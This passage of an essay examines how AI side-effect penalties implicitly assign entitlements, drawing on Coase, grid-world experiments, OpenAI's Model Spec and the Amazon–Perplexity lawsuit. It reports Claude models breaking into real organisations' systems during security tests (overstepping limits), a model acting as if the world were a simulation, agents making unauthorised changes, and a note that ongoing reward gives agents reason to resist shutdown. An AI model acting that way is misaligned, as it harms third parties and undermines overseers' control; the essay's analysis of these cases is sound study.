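| The system stops now | No lifts at all | Nobody in particular, since almost any service is better than none |
| The system carries on as it did yesterday | Priority for the top floor | The firm on the top floor |

An engineer could defend any of these as the natural meaning. The second, which looks the most literal, lets the system treat the tenants in almost any way, because even terrible service leaves nobody worse off than having only the stairs.

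Time complicates the first reading. *Low impact agency* warns that undoing a change made long ago may cause severe harm, because people have made decisions based on it. The top-floor firm, for example, may have signed its lease because of the fast lifts. The review describes offsetting over short periods as less worrying and sometimes useful, as when a robot closes the door behind it. English law makes a similar distinction by letting some long-standing uses become rights, as it did for the pub's air shaft. A designer would have to decide how much time must pass, and the grid worlds can't inform that decision because the vase episodes last only 20 steps.

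### Future tasks

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tried to give these ideas a firmer basis. They argued that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that breaks the vase can't later put flowers in it. So the agent earns a bonus for remaining able to do possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some state i. If the agent could reach that state in N_i steps, the task adds γ^N_i to the bonus.

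On its own, this bonus brings the sushi problem back, because future tasks may involve the sushi. The remedy is an imaginary reference agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. If the reference agent would need M_i steps, the task contributes

γ^max(N_i, M_i)

The value of each task depends on whichever agent, real or reference, would take longer to complete it. Once the diner has eaten in the reference world, the reference agent can never reach a state with the sushi, so that task contributes zero whatever the real agent does. If the reference agent could reach the vase in five steps and the real agent has broken it, the real agent loses γ^5. If the real agent could reach it in three, it gains nothing extra. In worlds without chance events, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

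The tests counted bad outcomes per episode. The program took the sushi in every episode without the reference agent and in none with it. A version that could handle larger rooms, using a neural network to estimate the bonus, reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. In the hardest room, where boxes stood between the agent and three coins, this version still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no bonus.

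Krakovna and colleagues also proved that, without chance events, no policy earns more of this bonus than the baseline policy. They define an interference incentive as a reason to depart from the baseline when there is no task to do. By this definition, following the baseline can never be interference, just as a default action can never be harmful in the formula that compares actions with it. The proof is sound, but it leaves the choice of baseline policy open, as they acknowledge. A different policy would also be free of interference if it were chosen as the baseline.

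Chance events raise a further problem. An appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes a room where a visitor comes in and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere on those occasions and should leave the vase intact on the others. This requires comparing each occasion with what would have happened on that same occasion, not with an average. According to the appendix, it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

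Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities instead, because in a chaotic world any single imagined history will differ enormously from the real one. That is a reasonable concern for systems like the weather. But suppose the visitor would have broken the vase one time in ten, and a robot prevents this but breaks the vase itself just as often. The probability of a broken vase hasn't changed, so comparing probabilities might show no impact, though the owner could fairly blame the robot.

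### What Lindner and colleagues objected to

The future-task method uses the ordinary inaction baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door and also a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna's solution is to give the agent the task reward for as long as the vase is intact, instead of once for moving it.

Lindner and colleagues give three objections to preventing offsetting by rewarding the finished state. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent pursue the finished state and ignore its side effects. Many tasks have no finished state, because the reward comes gradually. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is done has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest instead mapping which events are consequences of reaching the goal and letting the agent undo only the others. The agent would then close the door, which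 it opened only to get to the shop, and leave the vase off the belt. They had no version of this approach for tasks without a clear goal.

To illustrate why a deviation measure needs a notion of value, they imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and can choose among reactions that make the same product with different waste. If the penalty is the mass of waste beyond what an idle plant would produce, the system will choose a small amount of poison over a larger amount of oxygen. Adjusting λ only changes how much the plant runs. The neighbours would much rather have the oxygen, but their preference can't be inferred from the idle plant.

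### One learner and a scripted diner

In the rooms with a diner, a visitor or a pacing person, only the agent learns, and everyone else follows a script. The diner eats if the sushi arrives, but can't move to another seat, complain to the manager or pay the agent to leave the dish alone. No second diner wants the same dish. The tests therefore leave out bargaining, which is central to Coase's argument, and conflicts between two people with comparable claims.

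The simulations establish that changing only the baseline can change who ends up with something. This is stronger evidence than an analogy with the law, because the rest of the room stays the same. But the simulations can't show that the diner ought to have the sushi, since that judgment is built into the hidden score. They also don't show how often a deployed system would behave this way. The early tests supplied a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing, and exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical beyond a small grid.

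### Work from 2025 and 2026

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* still describes taking no action as the usual baseline in work on side effects, and newer methods often build on attainable utility preservation. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a similar term in a theory of agents that put safety ahead of their tasks. The term averages changes in a set of auxiliary quantities, which can include whether the off-switch still works. The off-switch suits a measure based on the agent's own situation because, unlike a village well, it is part of that situation.

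*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* tests the stepwise baseline in grid worlds where a person is in danger. They are based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns a point for reaching a goal and loses a hundredth of a point per step, with no explicit reward for sparing vats or saving people. A side-effect penalty, based on random auxiliary goals, discourages it from smashing vats. A second term uses the agent's own value estimates to evaluate the trapped person's position as though the agent were there. The agent can learn the value of being trapped because it also gets stuck if it walks into a vat.

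In a basic room with a trapped person, an agent with only the side-effect penalty left nearly all the vats intact and rescued the person in 0.3 per cent of cases. The person would stay in the vat if the agent did nothing, so smashing the vat counts as an impact but leaving the person there does not. With the second term added, the agent rescued the person in 99.8 per cent of cases. In a harder room with several vats, it rescued the person almost every time and left about half the vats intact, taking a detour to avoid smashing an empty one.

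The result is an improvement, because hardly anyone would protect the vat at the trapped person's expense. It is also an easy case, because no one owns the vats and no one has a claim that competes with the trapped person's. The two terms have separate weights, and when both were too low, the agent smashed empty vats to save time.

Some recent tests of language-model agents define damage without a baseline of inaction. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) looks for coding agents that complete a harmless request but also, for example, delete unrelated files or weaken access controls. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) judges agents by what the user authorised. Across 201 simulated office tasks and 11 leading models, agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous requests were the riskiest. Judging agents by authorisation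 makes the entitlement explicit instead of leaving it inside a baseline, but the entitlement belongs to the user. If the user authorises an agent to take the last free meeting room, the test doesn't protect a colleague who needed it.

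## Several affected parties: weights, blame and bargaining

The colleague who needed the last free meeting room would be more likely to get it if the agent's reward included her interests as well as the user's. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) built such agents in grid worlds. Other researchers divide the blame for a side effect among the machines that jointly caused it, or let the parties bargain. All three approaches can represent conflicts that a penalty based on the machine's own options leaves out. They might also seem to spare the designer from deciding in advance who is entitled to what.

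### Other people's welfare in the reward

In *Be Considerate*, the agent's reward when it finishes its task in state s′ is:

r = α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · (sum over V of P(V) · V(s′))

Here r₁ is the reward for the agent's own task, and V(s′) measures how well somebody else could do from s′ onwards. The agent may not know who will come next, so the formula averages over possible versions of V, each weighted by its probability P(V). As before, γ is a discount factor. The weights α₁ and α₂, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own reward and other people's welfare matter, respectively.

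In the main test, two agents each have to make a box in a factory that has only one key. Each step costs a point. In one version they work at the same time, the second agent follows a fixed routine, and the first agent's reward includes α₂ times whatever the second one earns:

| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
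| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

With the lowest weights, the first agent keeps the key and the second can't finish. The first agent loses only one point by returning the key, while the second gains 90, so even a very small weight changes the first agent's behaviour. When the weight passes 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first. The total stays the same, but the 8-point loss from waiting moves from the second agent to the first. At a weight of exactly 1 the two arrangements tie, so equal weights don't settle who should wait.

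Another example has three agents. Agents 1 and 3 want to reach an exit, and the shortest path runs through the garden of agent 2, who loses 20 points if somebody walks through it. If agent 1, the learner, gives agent 2 no weight, it crosses the garden. With a weight of 1, it walks around. With a weight of 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces agent 3 to take the long way too. Keeping agent 3 out of the garden is worth 20 points to agent 1 at a weight of 1 and 200 at a weight of 10, so the fence is worth building only at the higher weight.

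The calculation does not depend on who owns the land. If the path were a public right of way, the same numbers would lead to the same fence. Under equal weights, nobody has a prior claim and the larger loss decides the outcome, much as Coase proposed. This rule is reasonable when two people want the same key, but it favors anyone who minds a great deal. If agent 2 lost 200 points over the garden instead of 20, she would probably get her fence at a weight of 1. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that agents may earn rewards on very different scales, and that it may be hard to find weights that correct for this.

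They also tried a version that penalises the agent for leaving people worse off than they were at the start but doesn't reward it for making them better off. In their example, an agent plays with a doll and has to leave it somewhere for whoever comes next. If it maximises average welfare, it puts the doll near most of the others. If it considers only the worst case, it shortens the walk for whoever is furthest away. With the starting-state baseline, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for agent 6, whose advantage comes only from where the doll happened to be lying.

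### Power across many people

Some later work measures what people are able to do, which avoids comparing how much they mind. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a robot that tries to increase people's power without guessing what any of them wants. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a newer form of the measure from axioms. For each person h and each goal g that she might conceivably have, the robot estimates C, the probability that she would attain it, discounted for delay. Her power I, in bits, and the power P of the whole group are then:

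I(h) = log₂ (sum over g of C(h, g)^ζ)

P = −log₂ (sum over h of 2^(−ξ · I(h)))

The number ζ (zeta) is above 1, which favours goals that a person can attain reliably. The number ξ (xi) is above zero, and raising it gives more protection to the people with the least power. Suppose ξ is 1 and each person can attain k goals for certain and no others. Maximising P then means minimising the sum of everyone's 1/k.

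With Ben's mill on, Ben has 6 options and Ana has 1 in her garden, so this rule gives a sum of 1/6 + 1, or about 1.17. With the mill off, Ben has 1 and Ana has 5, and the sum is 1.20. Lower sums are better, so the robot would slightly prefer to leave the mill on. It would much prefer an arrangement that gave each of them 3 options, which scores 0.67. This is an advantage over adding up options, which would favor running the mill because that gives 7 options in total and the compromise gives only 6. If no compromise is possible, though, the result again depends on whether grinding wheat and grinding rye are separate goals.

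The measure also determines how much one person must gain to justify another's loss. According to the 2025 paper, when ξ is 1 and k is large, the robot may take one of a person's k options if it gives at least two more to someone else who has k, or at least five more to someone who has 2k. If the robot takes one of a person's two options, leaving them no choice, no gain to one other person who also started with two can make up for it. The 2026 paper generalises this to groups, showing that gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 other people cannot make up for the loss. When ξ is 3, gains to seven people are not enough, but gains to eight can be.

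Heitzig and Potham connect this protection to the idea of minimal individual rights, and concede that some of their axioms may seem extreme. The choice of ξ therefore openly introduces an entitlement. That entitlement doesn't help in the mill example, where either decision leaves one of the two people with a single option.

Under the anonymity axiom, the group's power may not depend on who has which amount, so the measure can't give Ana priority for having paid for the water. Ownership might still matter, because the robot's model of human behaviour includes social norms, and Heitzig and Potham hypothesize that the robot will follow norms that help most people attain their goals. Their 2025 experiment had one robot and one human in a small grid. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way. This is encouraging for a robot with one person to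 help, but it doesn't test how the measure divides power between two people.

### Help for one person at another's expense

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, did test a second person. Their simulations contain a user, an assistant that serves the user, and a bystander. They measure a person's empowerment by how much her actions reveal about where she will be three steps later. If she ends up in the same place whatever she does, her empowerment is zero. The bystander's loss is:

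D = J(reference) − J(assistant)

J is the bystander's empowerment added up over an episode, first with a reference assistant and then with the trained one. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered her. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts of a five-by-five grid for each of four kinds of assistant and trained each kind on two objectives. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

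| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Nobody told the assistants to hinder the bystander. One pushed boxes towards her goal and then stood on it for the rest of the episode. The 96 per cent figure comes from assistants that could hold her still for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as noise. An assistant that increased the user's empowerment already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to stop her.

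These percentages don't predict how often this would happen in a real building, because the program that generates the layouts starts by boxing the user in. The comparison between columns is better evidence. With the more capable assistants, changing only the objective made a large difference to the bystander.

The reference assistant acts at random, which in effect gives the bystander a claim to accidental help. In some layouts she starts in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box there because moving it wouldn't help the user. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment by omission. A random assistant sometimes shifts the box by accident, so the bystander does worse with the trained one. Compared with an assistant that never moved, the trained assistant would not have made her worse off by leaving the box alone.

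Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment, with equal weights. They tested it on 110 layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised her empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward and the bystander significantly more. Yang and colleagues say there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize", and leave open whose interests an assistant should serve. A user who has paid for the assistant may well object to equal weights, and the bystander may object if her empowerment is given less weight than the user's.

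### Shares of the blame

Sometimes several machines cause a side effect together. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, consider warehouse robots that do no harm alone but block a narrow corridor when several carry large shelves through it at once. A central monitor scores the joint side effect and then divides the penalty among the robots. Leaving out a tiny constant, the calculation is:

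b(i) = ½ · [R_max + R(s) − R_best(i)]

B(i) = R(s) · b(i) / (sum of b over all robots)

R(s) is the joint penalty in the present state, and R_max is the largest possible penalty. R_best(i) is the lowest penalty robot i could have produced by changing only what it controls, such as the size of its shelf. B(i) is robot i's share of the blame.

Suppose the joint penalty is 6 and the maximum is 10. One robot could have cut the penalty to 2 by carrying a smaller shelf, and the other could have done nothing to reduce it. Their values of b are 7 and 5, so the first robot gets 3.5 points of blame and the second gets 2.5. Rustagi and Saisubramanian intend robots that are already doing their best to receive smaller penalties. The second robot does receive a smaller penalty than the first, but it still gets more than a third of the blame for something it couldn't prevent. If both robots could have cut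 the penalty to 2, each would get 3.

The even split is consistent with Coase's view that the man with the wall and the man with the fires both caused the smoke. But the formula divides blame only among the robots. There would be no obstruction without people who want to use the corridor, and they could walk another way or come back later. If one worker counted as a third party, and any of the three could have removed the penalty completely by staying away, each would get 2 points. Leaving the worker out seems right in a warehouse, but it takes her use of the corridor as given, much as Bramwell did with the wall.

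Her claim is also limited. Rustagi and Saisubramanian rank the robots' tasks above avoiding side effects, so the robots clear the corridor only as far as their deliveries allow. Designers or human feedback supply the penalty function, which determines whose inconvenience counts at all.

Within those limits the method works fairly well. In one test, two small wheeled robots made deliveries on an indoor map where they couldn't avoid every side effect. When they ignored side effects, these occurred in about 40 per cent of the states they passed through. A version of the blame method that also learned from imagined alternatives reduced this to about 10 per cent. An adapted form of the considerate reward did worse than ignoring side effects, at about 47 per cent. Because the test used only one map and two robots, it is better evidence that dividing blame is workable than that it beats considerate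 rewards in general.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) starts instead from how far a group falls short of its best possible joint performance. One of its measures is how much an agent could have improved the result by changing only its own behaviour. In Coase's 1959 figures, the doctor loses $200 by moving out if the machinery runs. The confectioner could have cut the total loss by $100 by stopping the machinery, while the doctor could not have reduced it. The measure therefore attributes the whole shortfall to the confectioner, whoever has the legal right. This resembles blaming the cheapest cost avoider, and Simpson's objection about women who stay at home to avoid assault applies here too. The measure also assumes that the parties share a single goal, which the doctor and the confectioner did not.

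### Deals between AI agents

Bargaining lets people put their own value on what they stand to lose. Suppose a robot is carrying an urgent parcel, and getting through the corridor now is worth $8 to the recipient. A tenant's pram is in the way, and having it moved would cost her $5. As with the doctor and the confectioner, if bargaining is costless, the robot moves the pram whoever has the right. But if the tenant has the right to the space, the recipient must first pay her between $5 and $8.

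Lü (2025), in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*, formally proves one version of the theorem, starting from the assumption that every resource belongs to exactly one person. The proof therefore begins after someone has decided who owns the corridor. Lü also cites a result by the economist Leonid Hurwicz that the final use of a resource is the same whoever owns it at the start only if preferences are quasi-linear. This means roughly that how much a person would pay for something doesn't depend on how rich she is. A tenant with little money may not meet that condition, because she can refuse $8 for a space that she could never afford to buy.

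Until recently, hardly anyone would have negotiated over the position of a pram, because the conversation would have taken more effort than the space was worth. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could change this, because software may be able to do very cheaply the work that makes up transaction costs, from learning prices to checking that people keep to their contracts. The argument draws more on Coase's 1937 work on why firms exist than on his work on harm, but it also applies to neighbours. If the tenant's agent and the recipient's agent could settle the matter in a second, the designer's choice of baseline would have less effect on where the pram ends up.

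Shahidi and colleagues don't promise that this would make everyone better off. They say the overall result could be poor even if each person gains from using an agent, because of congestion, attempts to obscure prices, and effects on other agents. An agent also needs information about what its user wants. They expect this to be easier to provide for someone selling a house, who mostly cares about price and speed, than for a buyer with dozens of requirements. If the gap between buying and selling prices found for mugs applies even to a small matter like the pram, the tenant's agent can't name a price until it has been told whether the space is hers.

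Making bargaining easier would also make extortion of the kind Cavers feared easier. An agent that can send a thousand offers with almost no effort can send threats just as easily, unless the starting rights rule them out.

### Bargains that have to be learned

The usual Coase theorem assumes that the parties know what each outcome is worth to them. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, describes a 2024 result by Scheid and colleagues about two agents that must learn these values by repeated trial. Without property rights, the agents may not reach the best joint outcome, because each ignores its effect on the other. A suitable scheme of payments makes something like the Coase theorem hold for learners too. This supports Coase's remark that rights must be defined before they can be traded.

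Helou extends the idea to a setting where one party acts and the other, called the principal, is affected. The principal offers a payment τ for each possible action, so the rewards are:

acting party: r_a + τ

principal: r_p − τ

The payments cancel when the two rewards are added, so they can change what the acting party does without reducing the joint gain. The principal first experiments to find which payments work, then uses them to steer the acting party. Helou proves that, under certain assumptions about how the acting party learns and explores, the average shortfall from the best joint result shrinks towards zero.

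In this model τ can't be negative, so the acting party never pays. If the confectioner acts and the doctor is the principal, the doctor has to find out by experiment what payment will make the confectioner stop. This in effect gives the confectioner the right to make noise. To give the doctor a right to quiet, the model would have to allow payments from the confectioner to the doctor. Helou also cites research in which the acting party misleads the principal while the principal is still learning. The confectioner might, for example, keep pounding sugar at a loss for a few weeks so that the doctor overestimates the payment needed to stop him.

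### Many firms and no binding deal

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, give a case where bargaining fails even though everyone can see the problem. In their model, firms replace workers with AI, and the workers who lose their jobs then buy less from all the firms. Each of N identical firms saves s for every task it automates. The lost spending costs the firms ℓ in total, but the firm that automated the task bears only ℓ/N of it. A number k measures how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. If neither result hits a limit, the shares of tasks that firms automate when they act separately and when they act together are:

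separately: (s − ℓ/N) / k

together: (s − ℓ) / k

In their example, AI costs 30 per cent of a wage, workers spend half their income on the firms' products, and other sources replace 30 per cent of lost pay. So s is 0.70 of a wage and ℓ is 0.35. If k is one wage, the firms would do best collectively by automating 35 per cent of tasks. Acting separately, two firms automate 52.5 per cent and ten automate 66.5 per cent, and the share approaches 70 per cent as the number of firms grows.

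Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that voluntary agreements can't solve the problem of excess automation. Each firm does better by automating more, whatever the others do, so a promise to hold back would have to be enforced. This is true even with two firms, and the excess grows with the number of firms. The result is consistent with the Coase theorem, which assumes that agreements can be enforced. But it suggests that AI agents that are good at negotiating would help little unless their agreements were binding.

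The model also has a starting allocation. Each firm may automate without asking anyone, so rivals who want it to stop have to offer it something. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task, equal to the part of the demand loss that the firm doesn't bear. This kind of remedy, which Pigou favoured, makes the automating firm pay, and the revenue could fund retraining.

### A penalty that nobody receives

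An impact penalty also puts a price on what the machine does, but it goes to no one. The urgent parcel shows how this differs from a property rule and a liability rule. Suppose that one point of reward stands for one dollar, and compare each result with the robot waiting:

| Rule | What the robot does | Tenant | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant has the space under a property rule | Moves the pram with her consent | Gains $0 to $3 | Gains $3 to $0 |
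| Tenant has the space under a liability rule | Moves the pram and the recipient pays $5 | Breaks even | Gains $3 |
| Recipient has a right of way | Moves the pram | Loses $5 | Gains $8 |
| Impact penalty of 6 points | Moves the pram | Loses $5 | Gains $8 |
| Impact penalty of 10 points | Waits | No change | No change |

With a penalty of 6, the people involved end up exactly where they would be if the tenant had no right. The penalty lowers the robot's score but doesn't compensate her. With a penalty of 10, she keeps her space but can't sell it. Even if she would accept $6 to have the pram moved, her consent doesn't cancel the penalty, so the robot waits and both people miss a deal that would have suited them.

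As in the red-light case, a low penalty works like a liability rule without the compensation. A penalty high enough to stop the machine protects the tenant much as a property rule would, except that she can't waive the protection. Penalties are more like taxes or fines, although those raise money that a government could spend on the people affected.

Paying the victim isn't always an improvement. Coase argued that the people living near a factory should also face the cost of being there. A tenant who receives $5 each time a robot moves her pram has little reason to fold it up, but she would have a good reason if she received nothing. The robot's penalty doesn't reliably give her that reason either, because a penalty high enough to keep the robot away lets her leave the pram wherever she likes.

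A designer could bring the formula closer to either legal rule. If the robot's owner paid the tenant real money whenever the penalty applied, the penalty would work like damages. If the tenant could switch the penalty off by agreeing to the move, it would work more like a property rule. Either change would require a record of whose space it is, so that the software can identify whom to pay or ask.

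## Rules and disputes about what deployed AI agents may disturb

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, agents should already keep a record of what the user has allowed, but that record doesn't cover whose space the agent is acting in. In September 2025, the company added rules for agents that act in the world, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). One confines an agent to an agreed "scope of autonomy", and another requires it to control its side effects and tell the user about them.

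### The scope of autonomy

The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, how much time, money and access it may use, and when it must stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, an assistant helping a user plan a business trip to London proposes flights, three nights near Canary Wharf, a $4,000 limit and a 24-hour deadline, then asks whether to go ahead. OpenAI suggests recording such agreements with fields for permitted tools, latest time, maximum cost, constraints on the tools and further details. The agent may not go outside the scope without approval, even for the user's own good.

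None of these fields deals specifically with other people. If the assistant books the last room near Canary Wharf, another traveller has to stay further out, but the booking is within the scope. Few people would object, because travellers know that hotels sell rooms to whoever books first. A shared meeting room is a harder case, since colleagues may have their own understanding about who needs it most, and an agreement between one of them and an agent doesn't bind the rest.

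Within its scope, the agent should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and keep each action in proportion to the goal. OpenAI's examples of side effects include buying tickets, sending emails, deleting the user's files and changing outside documents. Even generating text can count, because it may use the user's time and money. This meaning is wider than "a change the task did not require", because it includes changes the task does require, such as buying tickets for a trip to London.

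Most of the examples involve harm to the user. In one, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI's preferred response is to show the user the list first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. A publisher loses a subscriber either way, but nobody expects the agent to ask the publisher. A measure that counted every change alike would include that loss. Leaving it out is surely right, because people are entitled to cancel a newsletter whenever they like.

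Other people get some protection, since the agent should prefer methods that cause little disruption "to the user, as well as non-users". OpenAI also has "root" rules, which neither users nor the developers who build on its models can override. In one example, a developer has set up a library assistant to print any book in full. The model should refuse when a user asks for one, because a rule about creators' rights takes priority over what the developer and the user want. While it is clear whom that rule protects, the rule on side effects doesn't specify which disruptions a non-user may complain about, so an agent has to get the answer from law, custom or its training.

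The agent therefore compares its actions mainly with what the user authorised. If two root rules conflict, the model should fall back on doing nothing. Doing nothing can be dangerous halfway through a task, as with the robot that lets go of a heavy box. OpenAI partly addresses this by telling agents to prepare for a sudden stop before they do anything irreversible, for instance by making a backup.

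### Who can waive the rule

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar in practice to an earlier one. But OpenAI had moved the rule on side effects from root level to user level, so users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he reported the assessment of Anthropic's model Claude Opus that it made no functional difference, given what users could already do.

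The change makes sense for damage to the user's own files, since people may consent to losing what is theirs, but it makes less sense for disruption to other people. The tenant with the pram couldn't switch off a penalty that protected her, even when she wanted to, and a user-level rule would let somebody else switch it off. The root rules on things like law and privacy still apply, but leaving a trolley in someone's way may not be illegal.

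The new version also addresses bystanders. Newsroom America reports that it says models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, consider the circumstances of the people affected, and follow relevant social and professional norms. Norms can fill gaps, much as implied terms do in a furniture mover's contract. They help least when people disagree about what the norm is, or when the activity is too new to have one.

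OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the guidance on side effects as a list of considerations for the model to balance against finishing the task quickly and well. This resembles the penalty formula, but without numbers. The essay also calls the meaning of "helpful and safe" a product of "inherently value-laden decision-making", and argues that a model would not know which trade-offs to make just by being more intelligent.

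The essay also explains why OpenAI leaves so much to users. If it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. That is a good reason for an AI company to be cautious about telling its customers how to live, but it is weaker when a customer and a bystander want incompatible things, because deferring to the customer then favours the customer over the bystander.

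Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's counterpart, its constitution for Claude. An agent with a considerate character might treat bystanders better than one that only checks a scope record. But it would still need to know what belongs to whom, because even a considerate agent can take someone else's property by mistake.

### Break-ins during security tests

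In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been assigned to break into a practice target. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access and the model took unauthorised actions on the internet.

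Nobody seems to dispute that the owners of the outside systems were wronged. They had not given permission, and Anthropic notified them and called the models' behaviour misaligned. No one proposed weighing the owners' losses against a failed exercise, though the conflict could be described as reciprocal, since the models would have failed if they had been kept out.

The description still depends on permission, because breaking into the practice target was the job, but doing much the same to a company that hadn't agreed to it was a serious wrong. According to Anthropic, none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope for the exercise. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack it, partly because the company shared the fictional target's name. When researchers reran parts of that episode with added clues that nobody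 had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Better information about permission therefore helped in that case. It helped less with Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence. A system can have the right rule about other people's property and still do damage if it concludes that the property isn't real.

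All three baselines would count the break-ins as deviations, provided the software predicted their effects correctly. The outside systems were undisturbed at the start and would have stayed that way if the models had done nothing, whether from the beginning or at any later step. But a model that expected to affect only a practice target might predict no real impact and incur no penalty. OpenAI has a root rule for its own models that covers this mistake. As Mowshowitz quotes it, a model should treat side effects as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if someone has described the task as part of a simulation.

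The incidents are good evidence that people can agree an act was wrong without first agreeing on a theory of rights. But they don't show that people can make this judgment without assuming any entitlements, because everyone involved already accepted that owners decide who may enter their systems.

### Amazon and the shopping agent

That assumption is much less secure when the owner has invited the public in. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that work in whatever apps their users connect. Users define what the agents may do on their own, but the companies that run those apps may disagree with what users allow. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform. He asks whether the agent may use any platform or whether the instruction has implied limits.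 He looks for answers in the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. But a user's consent doesn't by itself determine what a platform must tolerate.

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, concerns this problem. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can use a customer's password-protected Amazon account to search for and buy products. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products would not have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to protected computers, and under a similar Californian law.

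EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* summarises Amazon's complaints. Amazon said that Comet broke Amazon's terms of service, made shopping on the site worse and created privacy weaknesses. Amazon also said that it had to filter out ad views by AI agents before charging advertisers. Perplexity replied that Amazon had suffered no real harm.

Whether Amazon loses anything depends partly on what the customer would have done without the agent. Suppose a purchase earns Amazon $3, and a customer who shops by hand also sees advertising worth $1 to Amazon. An agent that makes the purchase for her leaves Amazon $3 better off if she would otherwise have bought nothing, but $1 worse off if she would otherwise have shopped by hand. Even then, the lost dollar is a harm in Feinberg's sense only if Amazon has a right to her attention. An ordinary shop also loses sales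 when people walk past its displays, and it can't sue them.

On 9 March 2026 a federal district court, the first court to rule, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before a full trial. The court found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, soon paused the order (Weld, 2026, *9th Circ. Pauses Ban On Perplexity Bot's Amazon Shopping*). In April Amazon urged the judges to keep the ban and called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*).

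On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first federal appeals court to consider how the statute applies to AI agents. The judges thought that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes their reasoning, which relied on how the software works. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating the site, so it depends on the customer's directions as well as on Perplexity.

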